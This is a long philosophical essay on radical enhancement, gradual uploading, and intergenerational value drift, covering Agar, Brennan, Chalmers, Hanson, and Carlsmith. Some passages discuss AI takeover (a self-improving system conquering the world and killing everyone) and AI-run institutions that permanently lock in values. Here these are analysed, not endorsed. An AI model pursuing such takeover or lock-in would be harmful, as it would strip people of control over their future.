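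Agar's argument begins with memory. As John Danaher explains in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, people rebuild their past from sketchy records, using what they now know and care about, rather than replaying it like a video. Agar suspects that Ronald Reagan forgot he had been president because Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the background knowledge he needed to rebuild those memories, even though some records of his presidency probably remained in his brain.

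Radically enhanced people could recall whatever they liked, but they might not want to recall their earlier lives. Danaher was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote the summary, but a superhuman Danaher would probably not think the ride worth remembering. Agar's example is Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*, who learns to sense radio waves and switch off pain, and then cares less and less about who she used to be. Agar claims only that radical enhancement could cut people off from their past in this way, and that the risk makes it imprudent. The later person might not be you, or might be you but have a life that holds little value for you now.

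He also defends what people care about now. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he writes that readers love Jane Austen's novels for what they reveal about human beings, and that people value the distinctively human ways they relate to those closest to them. A posthuman, meaning someone whose abilities are far beyond the human range, might value neither. Agar sees nothing objectively inferior about being a posthuman or a chimpanzee, but given his own values, he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either.

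In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies thinks this argument doesn't need a special appeal to human values. A young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father has the same kind of reason to resist that change, even though ruthless capitalism is a human outlook. Davies also thinks Agar overestimates the loss. An enhanced music lover might tire of Bach but would probably still love music, and could share that love with an enhanced partner. Agar's warning therefore applies mainly to people whose sense of self centers on particular relationships, and less to those who don't much like who they are.

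### Growing up a second time

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from a bias towards the way things are. They suggest asking people who think it would be bad to raise everyone's intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Anyone who answers no should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because these span a wider range of levels, which is more likely to contain the best one.

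They compare large enhancements to growing up. Children's mental abilities increase enormously, and their interests change so much that they become very different people, but nobody thinks that growing up is bad for them. So it might also be good for adults to go on growing.

Danaher sets out Agar's answer in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014). Agar defines adulthood as the stage when someone can make final decisions about the direction of their own life. Children's decisions aren't final because their adult selves will be better informed, so responsible parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army. Agar argues that adults who expect radical enhancement return to a child's position. They have to treat their marriages and careers as provisional, in case a future self with unknown values rejects them, and they have no posthuman parents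 to guide them. If each enhancement leads them to expect another, they never become adults in Agar's sense.

Danaher replies that Agar's definition nearly settles the question in advance, since it leaves hardly any room for adults to change their values in a worthwhile way. He adds that once a few people have been radically enhanced, they will be able to guide others. In his letter, Agar says that adults have authority because of their rational capacities, and that a future enhanced self has authority only over people who expect to become it. Most children want to grow up, but adults who don't expect radical enhancement can ignore an imaginary superior who finds Austen worthless.

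This reply reassures people who have already decided against radical enhancement, but it does little to help those who are undecided. Smaller steps would also make the worry about endless childhood less pressing, since few people would treat their marriage as provisional if they expected to be 10 per cent cleverer in a few years.

### Danaher's question about speed

Danaher also asks why people couldn't become posthuman gradually, with each stage keeping a strong link to the one before. The final being would differ greatly from the first, but an adult also differs greatly from an infant, and an infant from a fertilised egg.

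Agar grants that an abrupt change is "intuitively more frightening" than a gradual one, but thinks people can have good reason to resist either. Becoming demented overnight would be terrifying, but people also try to prevent dementia that comes on slowly.

The comparison with dementia shows that slowness doesn't make a bad result good, but it doesn't show that becoming posthuman is a bad result. Almost everybody agrees that dementia is bad, including people in its early stages. If Agar had compared enhancement with growing up, which is just as slow and also transforms a person's interests, the same reasoning would have favoured enhancement. He can't object that people would lose abilities either, because enhancement increases their abilities. His objection has to rest on the claim that it is bad for people to lose their current commitments, even if they gain others they will like better.

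That claim is plausible for some losses. Parfit said he would regret ceasing to love the people he now loves, even if his mental life remained continuous. But it can't hold for every large change, since most adults are glad to have lost many of the commitments they had at ten.

Danaher's suggestion answers the worry about identity better than the worry about commitments. Even if each stage is strongly linked to the one before, the last may have almost no link to the first. Someone who becomes slightly stronger each year will still remember last year's long bicycle ride with pride, but after a hundred such years they may have forgotten the first ride as completely as if they had been transformed overnight.

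Slow enhancement does have one advantage over slow dementia. People who enhance themselves in stages can refuse the next stage, as long as they still want to, whereas people with dementia can't halt the disease when they see where it is leading.

### Brennan's weak transhumanism

Transhumanists want people to use technology to go far beyond present human limits. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes a gradual way to do this. He thinks Agar's arguments assume that adults with no previous enhancements will receive a radical one. A whole society could instead become moderately enhanced, get used to it, and then take another moderate step. Their descendants could continue until they had abilities that we would call radical.

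As Brennan describes it, the process must meet three conditions:

- Any new enhancement must have only a moderate effect compared with the recipient's own baseline.
- Scientists should measure that baseline at the age of two or later.
- Where later enhancements would otherwise add up to a radical change from the baseline, people must receive some of them before birth or in early childhood.

Long pauses would separate the stages, with roughly one set of enhancements per generation. Each generation would debate the next stage and have a democratic say in whether to go ahead, and it could always stop. If the only enhancement available was a radical one, society should not proceed. Brennan admits that many transhumanists will be disappointed, because they are unlikely to live to see the radical stage and nobody is guaranteed to reach it.

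Suppose that each generation raises some ability by 10 per cent. After $n$ generations, the ability is $1.1^n$ times what it was at the start. After 25 generations, or roughly 600 to 750 years, it is nearly eleven times as great, though each generation has gained only 10 per cent on its parents. If children receive all the earlier enhancements by the age of two and the newest one as adults, the figures are:

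| Generation | Potential by age two, compared with an unenhanced child | Added later in life | Adult ability, compared with an unenhanced adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | the same | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10th | 2.4 times | 10% | 2.6 times |
| 25th | 9.8 times | 10% | 10.8 times |

Nobody in the table gets more than a 10 per cent boost after the age of two, but the last children receive nearly all of the increase before then. Brennan thinks this is harmless because very young children have only a rudimentary sense of themselves and no settled values to lose. On average, people remember nothing from before their third birthday. This seems a good answer to Agar's fear that people will lose touch with their past selves. But the protection comes from the children's age, and a child who received an elevenfold increase in a single leap at birth would have no past self to lose touch with either.

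The slow schedule does more to protect relationships between people. When Danaher asked about children born posthuman, Agar agreed that they would not face the problem of changing values. But he thought many parents would not want a child who regarded them as contemptibly primitive, and mentioned *The Midwich Cuckoos*, a novel in which human parents can't relate to children with far greater minds. On Brennan's schedule, children are 10 per cent ahead of their parents, 21 per cent ahead of their grandparents and 33 per cent ahead of their great-grandparents, which most families could probably tolerate.

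Brennan's first condition also limits how much a person can change in one lifetime. An ordinary thirty-year-old enhanced by 10 per cent a year would be radically enhanced by fifty-five. Each step would be moderate, but the total would break the rule if the baseline stayed where it was in childhood. Gandhi's pills were dangerous because his baseline moved each time he took one, whereas Brennan lets the baseline move only from one generation to the next.

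The size of a change in ability is also only a rough guide to how much values will change. Nobody knows how far a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would change what people care about, and it might affect some people much more than others. Brennan says an enhancement is not moderate if it has radical effects on too many people, but a society would discover those effects only after using it.

Bostrom and Ord describe another way that small steps could add up to a radical change. A poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent enhancement to make up for it. Years later the poison fades, leaving everyone cleverer than they were before the poisoning, and it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. This happens repeatedly until people are far more intelligent than they are today. Bostrom and Ord ask at which point anyone should have refused the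 treatment or preserved the poison. Any particular answer would seem arbitrary, but it was just as hard to say which of Gandhi's pills went too far, and that didn't make all of them harmless. Someone who objects to the final result still has to explain what is wrong with it.

### Objections to the slow route

One worry is that even moderate changes to the brain can make people feel unlike themselves. Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease and obsessive-compulsive disorder with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send pulses into the brain. Some patients develop new dispositions and wonder whether these come from them or from the device. Brennan replies that these patients wanted relief from their symptoms and didn't expect a new personality, whereas people who choose enhancement would want their minds to change and could prepare for it. He recommends psychological support before and after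 the enhancement, and feedback from friends and family. That might well help, but he concedes there isn't yet enough evidence to know. An enhancement can also bring a change the person didn't want, such as less patience along with a better memory.

Brennan also considers whether repeated enhancement could pass a tipping point, as climate warming might. He thinks the long pauses would let scientists notice trouble, and that a society that enhances itself once a generation won't come to depend on the process. The second claim is doubtful. Bostrom and Ord expect that a more intelligent population would redesign its schools and might adopt more complicated laws and taxes. After a few generations, people might need their enhancements to cope with ordinary life. They could still decline the next stage, but going back would be much harder, especially for people whose parents had chosen their enhancements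 before they were born.

The gradual schedule protects only those who take part in it, and some people would refuse from the start, as the Amish reject much modern technology. If abilities rose by 10 per cent per generation, the rest of society would have twice their abilities after about eight generations. Agar fears that people with far greater capacities might come to have a higher moral status than ordinary persons, and might then treat them as people now treat animals, for example by using them in medical experiments. He also expects the unenhanced to lose interest in science they can't understand.

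Brennan accepts that some people will be left behind, and says it would be unreasonable to wait for everyone on earth to agree. There was no global vote on the internet or mobile phones either. But if those who abstained, or their descendants, later wanted to catch up, he would let them make the whole change at once, after an assessment like the one some countries require before voluntary euthanasia. He says they would be choosing to "psychologically euthanise" themselves. This exception is fair to people who have fallen behind, but it allows the abrupt break that the rest of the plan is meant to avoid.

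Another objection is a version of the heap paradox, since nobody can say how many moderate enhancements make a radical one. Brennan answers that people can recognise clear cases, such as running at 100 miles an hour or living for a thousand years. He lists four signs of a radical enhancement:

- It allows something that no unenhanced human could do.
- It starts a serious debate about moral status.
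- It greatly changes how vulnerable people are.
- It leaves enhanced and unenhanced people unable to relate to each other.

Only the first sign is necessary, and it isn't sufficient. Brennan thinks an enhancement that let people jump ten feet straight up would not be radical, although the record is 5.4 feet.

The list doesn't specify which people to compare. The twenty-fifth generation may show none of the four signs compared with its parents, but all of them compared with people today. A society that compared each generation only with its parents would never find that it had done anything radical.

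The last objection concerns humanity as a whole. Even if the plan succeeds and no individual loses their values, the radically enhanced people at the end may be unable to appreciate their unenhanced ancestors' achievements or learn from their experiences. Brennan first suggests that they would still admire these achievements as "impressive for an unenhanced person", but he doubts this because people today care much less about *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, than about their own species.

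He then asks whether they would care more if the change had been recent, and imagines that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* only 300 to 500 years ago. He thinks we would probably be more curious about that species, but our curiosity would be biological. We would still look for our cultural and philosophical history among members of our own species.

Brennan concedes that the slow route could cut posthumans off from the people who came before them. He argues that this would be an acceptable loss for the sake of progress, since people would have chosen the route in the hope of improving human nature and could have stopped if things got worse. But each generation would judge improvement by its own standards. People today would have a say only in the first stage, and those who approved the twenty-fifth might already have lost interest in what today's people valued. Approval at each stage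 would show that nobody forced the change on an unwilling society, but to show that the loss was worthwhile, someone would have to compare everything people gained with everything they lost.

### Replacing the brain bit by bit

Some transhumanists hope to become posthuman within their lifetimes by replacing their brains with computers. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose surgeon replaces 1 per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. Dave seems to survive the first month. If he also survives every later month, the man with a wholly artificial brain after a hundred months is Dave.

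Chalmers recognises that this is a sorites argument, and that one could reply that survival comes in degrees and the process slowly kills Dave. But the matter in ordinary brains also changes over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them. Chalmers is therefore fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and considers it the safest kind. He then shortens the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no speed at which Dave clearly fails to survive, so the argument for slow replacement also supports fast replacement.

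Weir (2024) says in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits perform the functions of the neurons they replace, but Weir thinks this is evidence of survival only if we already assume that a person survives whenever the brain's functions continue.

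Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that gradual replacement is better than sudden replacement. At a thousand neurons a second, replacing a whole brain would take about a thousand days. Weber points out that most people think a tree can survive the slow replacement of its parts, but not the replacement of every cell at once. He explains this by what he calls immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones. Slow replacement involves a lot of immanent causation, while sudden replacement involves little or none, and the rate of replacement is only a sign of this difference.

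If Weber is right, the same idea might apply to values. A person who comes to a new value by thinking about their old ones has largely caused the change themselves, even if it takes only an afternoon. They would play a smaller part in the change if a device gradually installed the value over ten years.

Dave's values stay the same throughout, but Chalmers also briefly considers people whose minds become far more powerful. He thinks it reasonable to say that they survive if the overhaul proceeds one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity between stages. This addresses identity but not Agar's other worry, because people could survive every stage and still stop caring about everything they now love.

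The philosopher Susan Schneider is more cautious about merging with AI. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she criticises the view that a person is a pattern of information, which would allow the person to move to a computer. If a scan copied the pattern and left the original alive, two people would have the same pattern, and they couldn't both be the original. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Scanning a brain and running the result elsewhere would break this path, whereas replacing neurons inside the skull might not. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) argues that the possibility of several copies doesn't rule out surviving an upload.

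In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a product called Merge, which enhances customers' minds and moves them to the cloud over five years. On the view that people are essentially their brains and bodies, spreading the change over five years doesn't help them survive, because the product still replaces brain tissue with something else. If people are chains of psychological connections, a gradual process might preserve them, as long as no stage changed their memories or personality too drastically.

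Customers couldn't count on discovering a mistake during the five years either. Turner and Schneider point out that an upload would have all the original person's memories and would probably believe it was that person, whether or not it was. They want a regulator to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute over personal identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They also suggest that customers see a counsellor first, as many patients do before genetic tests. For now, they recommend biological enhancements over those that replace parts of the brain.

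### A reason to become posthuman

Weir thinks transhumanists face a deeper problem, because they rely on two incompatible views of what a person is. They usually want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy a better life. Weir argues that this makes sense only on the intuitive view that there is always a definite answer to whether some future person will be you, perhaps because you have an indivisible soul. But to explain how someone could survive as a machine, transhumanists usually adopt something closer to Parfit's view that a person's survival consists only of physical and psychological continuities. If Parfit is right that identity doesn't matter on this view, adopting it removes their usual reason for wanting to become posthuman.

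One reply is that people who accept Parfit's view should value those continuities as much as they used to value survival. Weir compares these people to someone who treasures amethyst because they believe it prevents drunkenness. When they learn that it is ordinary violet quartz, they may reasonably treasure it less. But people can have several reasons for valuing the same thing. Someone who wants to live on to finish a book or see their children grow up might still care about a future person who has their memories and affections and would do these things, even if there were no deeper fact about identity.

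Weir grants that some people would value these continuities for their own sake, but thinks those people should prefer enhancements that preserve as much of the person as possible. This advice favours small changes over large ones, but it doesn't show that many small changes are better than one large change that removes the same connections.

Intuitively, small steps might reduce the risk of accidentally replacing the original person, but the risks could add up. If each of a hundred steps had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending that person's existence, the chance of surviving them all would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. Feeling unchanged after fifty steps would be no evidence of having survived them, because a replacement would feel the same.

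Brennan's plan avoids this dilemma because nobody has to survive becoming posthuman. People remain close to what they were in childhood, and only their distant descendants are posthuman. But the plan also lacks the main attraction of transhumanism for many of its supporters. They might still want their descendants to have better lives, but someone who hopes to live a thousand years gains very little from a plan that takes twenty-five generations.

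## Values that drift over generations: Hanson and Carlsmith

Under Brennan's plan, the posthumans are remote descendants whose values nobody alive today can choose. The economist Robin Hanson thinks every generation is already in that position. He expects people's descendants to have alien values even if nobody enhances a brain or builds a dangerous AI system, and he suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the comparison uncomfortable but concludes instead that if ordinary drift would lead somewhere terrible, people have a reason to steer it.

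### Why Hanson expects alien descendants

Hanson's argument has three premises:

- Humans are culturally plastic, as anthropologists have shown in great detail.
- Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
- Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, people's descendants will soon have very different values, whether or not they are machines. Some of these descendants may also arrive early enough to live alongside, and have more power than, the people they replace.

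The second premise has some support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), give the example of farming, which led larger groups to live close together and favoured more hierarchical politics. People probably became more accepting of hierarchy as a result. Hanson thinks wealth has since reversed part of this change, so that people accept orders and authority at work but live more like foragers at home.

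The third premise is an extrapolation from earlier accelerations. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defended his view. According to Hanson, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when humans were foragers, then every 1,000 years until a few centuries ago, and now doubles roughly every 15 years. The two accelerations were about 250-fold and 67-fold, so a further fiftyfold acceleration would fit the pattern, and it would make the economy double every three or four months.

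Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, and even if the economy did jump again, human values might not keep up. If people form most of their values while growing up, a society's values can't change much faster than one generation replaces another. This limit doesn't apply to AI, because developers can train a new system every few months. AI would then be more important to the argument than Hanson suggests.

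In the takeover that worries people most, one AI system suddenly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone in pursuit of its own values. Hanson sees three main differences between this scenario and the default future. Its new minds come from engineering instead of sex and parenting, the change is much faster, and a single AI system is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first difference matters much and finds the speed implausible.

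Hanson had made a similar point earlier, in a comment that a reader reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*. He takes a warning about AI by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon and replaces the machines in it with "descendants", to show that the warning doesn't depend on AI. He likens people who would hold back progress until they can control their descendants' values to political totalitarians, calling them "value totalitarians", though he admits that their solution deserves consideration. One commenter on the repost replies that calling a nuclear weapon our child wouldn't oblige us to treat it like one.

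In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AI systems are literally our descendants. He defines people's "genes" as whatever shapes their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that for at least ten thousand years most of these have been in culture instead of DNA. He counts AI systems as descendants because developers are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music and law, which they will pass on to the systems they help to build. He adds that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that side with their own generation against their descendants.

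Hanson expects companies to train AI systems to fit into the human economy. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, thinks Hanson is too quick to infer from this that the systems will have something like human values. Hanson also appeals to natural selection, but according to Lantz, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that only moral reasoning can show which group a person should favour. That seems right, since natural selection has also favoured many things that people rightly resist.

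### Who has to live among strangers

Hanson mentions that a decade might bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do at the current rate. Someone with 40 years left would then live through 4,000 years' worth of change. That would be much more than the change from the Bronze Age to today, because culture used to change more slowly.

At the current rate, the same change would take about 160 generations, and someone who lived to 80 would see 2 per cent of it. The pace therefore determines whether anyone has to live through most of the change.

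Hanson's doubling times give a rough idea of how this has changed, if cultural change keeps pace with the economy:

| Period | Economy doubles every | Doublings in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years ago | 250,000 years | 0.00016 |
| A few centuries ago | 1,000 years | 0.04 |
| Today | 15 years | 2.7 |
| Fifty times faster than today | 0.3 years | 133 |

Fewer than three doublings are enough for people to notice that values have changed. In the Jim Rutt Show episode *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, Hanson says old people find that even what seemed to be their culture's deepest values have changed in their lifetime.

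In his 2012 comment, Hanson attributes the growing conflict between generations to faster change combined with constant or longer lives. What matters, then, is how much change happens within a lifetime. If medicine let people live 4,000 more years, they would live through 4,000 more years of change at the current rate. Halving the rate of change would therefore give no protection if people also lived twice as long.

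Living among people with strange values is unpleasant, but it becomes dangerous if they also hold most of the power. Hanson hopes that older minds could retire to the margins and live off their investments, though he says this is far from assured. In his conversation with Aaronson, he argued that someone moving abroad should care more about whether the country has a stable legal system than about whether its people share their values. Aaronson replied that a Jewish person thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to consider the culture too, because law and culture evolve together. Fast drift makes this a serious problem for Hanson, because the laws protecting an old person's property would have to survive 4,000 years' worth of cultural change in 40 years.

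Aaronson also told Hanson that the rate of change is the key factor. He thinks people accept a future in which each generation changes by 1 per cent, even if the eventual result is very different, but would be much more worried by something like an alien invasion. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of the previous one's values, half of the original values are left after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years at 25 years per generation. At a hundred times that speed, only $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, would be left after one generation.

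Part of Aaronson's reason is that people have much less opportunity to influence something that replaces them abruptly. This supports having influence, which slow change allows but doesn't guarantee. He also says he identifies with his two-year-old self, despite having little in common with him, because he can trace a continuous line between them. Hanson answered that AI will also change continuously, since each new version will differ only slightly from the last. If small differences between successive versions are enough for continuity, Hanson is right, and a series of AI systems could go from nearly human values to alien ones in a few years without a break.

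### Discounting by change instead of time

Hanson remarked that faster change makes value drift worse only for people who discount the future at an intermediate rate. Whether drift is fast or slow, people who care only about the next few months will hardly notice it, and people who care equally about all times will eventually lose nearly everything.

A simple model shows the pattern. Suppose that someone's concern for the future falls at a rate $r$ per year, while the world loses what they value at a rate $k$ per year. All the future value they care about then adds up to $\int_0^\infty e^{-(r+k)t}\,dt = 1/(r+k)$. Without drift it would be $1/r$, so the share that survives drift is

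$$\frac{r}{r+k}$$

The following figures compare drift of 0.1 per cent a year with drift fifty times as fast:

| Discount rate per year | Share that survives slow drift | Share that survives fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 2% | 95% | 29% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 0.02% |

Only the person in the middle row has a strong reason to care about the speed of change.

Hanson thinks this person is wrong to discount by years. He thinks altruistic concern for the future should fall with the amount of change instead. In the model, this means setting $r$ to a fixed multiple $m$ of $k$. The surviving share is then $m/(m+1)$, which doesn't depend on the speed of change. Someone with $m=1$ loses half of what they care about, whatever the pace.

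This rule makes sense for people who care about the future because it continues their own way of life. Parfit similarly thought it could be rational for people to care less about a later self who shares few of their memories and aims. But much altruism doesn't depend on a way of life continuing. A child who goes hungry in ten years will suffer just as much if the culture has changed a great deal by then. The rule also doesn't help people who expect to be alive in ten years and will have to live with the change.

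### Have core values really changed?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, challenged the premise that human values have changed so much. In Lantz's account, she suggested that people's instrumental values (things they want as a means to something else) change a lot, but that their core values, such as experiencing happiness, have changed little. She also thought that AI systems could have any values, whereas human biology might keep people's values within limits.

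Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that people are bad at telling which of their values are fundamental, such as whether they want friends so that they can have sex, or sex so that their friends will like them. He also pointed out that whether a value has survived depends on how abstractly one describes it. Someone could say that it's fine if a song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as music survives, or if music disappears as long as people enjoy something similarly complex and skilful. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop.

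Grace answered that people have reason to preserve whatever they actually value. She was confident that a world in which nothing happened except a number going up in a ledger would leave out everything she cared about, even if she wasn't sure what that was. This is a good reply, because people can recognise a clear loss without having a complete theory of their values.

The disagreement affects what history can show about slow value change. If Hanson is right, humanity has already slowly replaced its deepest values several times, and most people today are glad of the result. If Grace is right, past slow changes were mostly superficial and nobody has yet seen what happens when a society gradually loses its core values, so history is no evidence that such a loss is acceptable.

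Grace also asked whether people should delay change to gain more control over future values. Hanson thought delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run, because people learn about most things by trying them. He said that if engineers in 1960 had thought about computers for twenty years before building any more, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. The analogy works less well for values, because people who try out a new set may no longer be able to tell if it is bad, while engineers can still recognize a bad computer after building it.

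### Would the Greeks approve?

Hanson thinks that if earlier generations had been able to see the future and vote on it, they would have rejected most of the changes that produced the modern world. He thinks progress happened partly because they didn't know what was coming. On this view, it is a benefit that people can fail to see where slow change is leading, though this is usually a reason to distrust it.

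This argument relies on people today being glad that nobody stopped the changes. Carlsmith replies that their gladness proves very little. Nearly anyone, whatever their values, is glad to have come into existence instead of someone with different values. If people today created a future full of beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had given them different values.

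Carlsmith asks whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make later values more Greek. A traditional answer is yes. Aristotle defended slavery, but if someone could explain to him why no person is by nature another's property, he might come to agree. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

This is the test of reflective endorsement applied to a civilization, and speed is not part of it. If Aristotle would have accepted the argument against slavery, it wouldn't matter whether the world took an afternoon or two thousand years to accept it. Nor would a slow change to some modern value be any better in his eyes if he would have rejected that value even after full reflection.

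It is hard to know how ancient Greeks would judge the modern world. According to Lantz, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Hanson that an average ancient Greek would see a lot of good in it after the initial shock, and would on reflection endorse most of its values. Hanson said the visitor might still be bothered that people no longer worship the Greek gods or honour their family lines, that they talk back to authority, and that they put romance before family duty. Mowshowitz thought the Greeks held many of these values for practical reasons, and would stop worshipping Apollo if they learned that it brought no benefits. Hanson doubted that people think of their attitudes to marriage, war or death in this way.

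Carlsmith also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. But their reactions would probably vary by value and by person. The people Aristotle's friends enslaved would have needed much less persuading that slavery was wrong than Aristotle would, and a priest of Apollo might never have accepted modern views on religion.

Hanson can't easily accept the traditional answer, because he thinks argument had little to do with how values changed. Carlsmith points out that Hanson seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by modern values even after reflection, and that people today should follow the Greeks' example and leave the future alone. Anyone who follows that advice should expect to be horrified by future values too. If drift would make the future worthless by present standards even on reflection, someone who cares about the future has a reason to control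 it more.

One could defend Hanson by saying that the future belongs to the people who will live in it. He told Grace that it doesn't seem fair to stop descendants from choosing what they become. But people's choices today will affect what those descendants value anyway. Carlsmith gives the example of a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone who diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, hasn't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith adds that present-day AI training is less like this, since developers don't create a mind from scratch, and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

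Even so, Carlsmith admits some discomfort about trying to control the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice it. The same discomfort should arise when people try to control the values of AI systems. He doesn't think this shows that steering values is wrong, since people can steer while leaving room for moral progress they would endorse. But he wants those who steer to understand the danger behind the discomfort.

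### Do human values diverge as well?

In a later essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks how far this distrust should go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on the dangers of AI, has argued that value is fragile, meaning that two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations and still favour completely different outcomes when someone pursues each to an extreme. For example, a powerful AI system that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of one perfect experience.

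Carlsmith points out that this applies to humans too. Some of his friends approve of futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as one in which people have wonderful experiences inside a simulation. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

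Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, finds a similarly general argument in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, they hold that even if you know how evolution or training produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in other conditions. This argument also applies to human minds, since evolution produced them and the future will put them in very different conditions.

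One way to avoid this problem is to claim that nearly all humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to produce such agreement.

Without such convergence, the distrust has no obvious stopping point. A person might read a book, fall in love or have indigestion and end up with slightly different values. If every small difference ruins the future, they can't trust even who they will be tomorrow, and should want absolute power now. Carlsmith presents this view to show what the assumptions imply if nothing limits them. He doesn't endorse it, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either.

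On this extreme view, slow drift is almost as bad as sudden change, because the first small step already destroys nearly everything. This conclusion assumes that somebody will eventually pursue one set of values with enormous power. Where many people share power and have to live with each other, a 1 per cent difference in values usually has modest effects. People who want slow change to be safe therefore have a reason to prevent anyone from gaining that much power. Carlsmith thinks many humans would do far better with the future than a machine that wants paperclips.

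### Hanson's later worry about drift

Hanson has since become worried about drift himself. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures now change in ways that have little to do with what helps them survive. The world economy has doubled more often than every twenty years for over a century, so cultures have had to cope with a rapidly changing environment. People also admire activists who push for large cultural changes for reasons other than helping the culture survive. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. And because people are healthy, rich and peaceful, cultures rarely die out.

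Evolution needs variety and selection to correct mistakes. If one of a thousand separate cultures adopts a harmful custom, that culture may shrink while the others carry on. If there is only one culture, everyone adopts the custom and nobody can see how things would have gone without it. Slower change would give selection more time to work, but this only helps if there are alternatives to select from.

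*Considerations on Cultural Drift* summarises Hanson's forecast that world population will start to fall, and that innovation will stop in about 50 to 100 years. He expects recovery to take centuries and to depend on the descendants of insular groups that have many children. In The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that unless the present world order changes course radically, a more adaptive successor will probably replace it.

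Hanson's earlier and later views are consistent if he judges values by how adaptive they are. He accepted drift towards strange values when he expected competition to keep his descendants capable and numerous, and he objects to drift that makes them fewer. But a value can spread without being good. A closed sect that denied its daughters an education might outgrow its neighbours for centuries, which would reassure few people who worry about the future of their values.

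### Stopping the drift altogether

People who dislike drift have so far had little success in preventing it, because rulers die, enemies invade and new technologies favour new customs. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence could remove these obstacles. They define global value lock-in as a point after which everyone powerful holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely ever to adopt others. They think an institution run by AI systems could keep values locked in for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

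The institution would first store its values in detail, perhaps as whole minds that it could question about new situations. It would keep many copies in different places and use error correction to repair damage. Its working AI systems might still change as they learned, so for important decisions the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and tell that copy only what it needed to know. It could also ask many systems with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. If each system independently judged wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time with three systems and about 0.03 per cent of the time with eleven.

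Voting removes only drift that is effectively random. If the same experience or argument changes every system in the same direction, the majority will change too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its systems away from anything that might cause this, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift from within. They write mainly about what will be possible, and much less about whether anyone will do it.

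Lock-in can also be gradual. A dominant group might first make its rule stable for a few decades, then use that time to make it stable for centuries, and only later decide which values to preserve. This allows more reflection than a sudden decision would. But there might never be a single moment when the values become fixed, so people who would have opposed a permanent decision might never get the chance to do so.

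Over long periods, even a small annual risk becomes large. If society had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, the chance of having done so would be 63 per cent after a thousand years and over 99.99 per cent after ten thousand. A society that lets its values drift may therefore end up fixed on whatever values happen to be dominant when the drift stops.

Fast change may push people towards lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up the political and technological changes that lead to wars and shifts of power. People who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their own lives might then have to make society far more stable than it is now, and extending that stability indefinitely might take little extra effort. If change were slower, they would have less reason to stabilise society in the first place.

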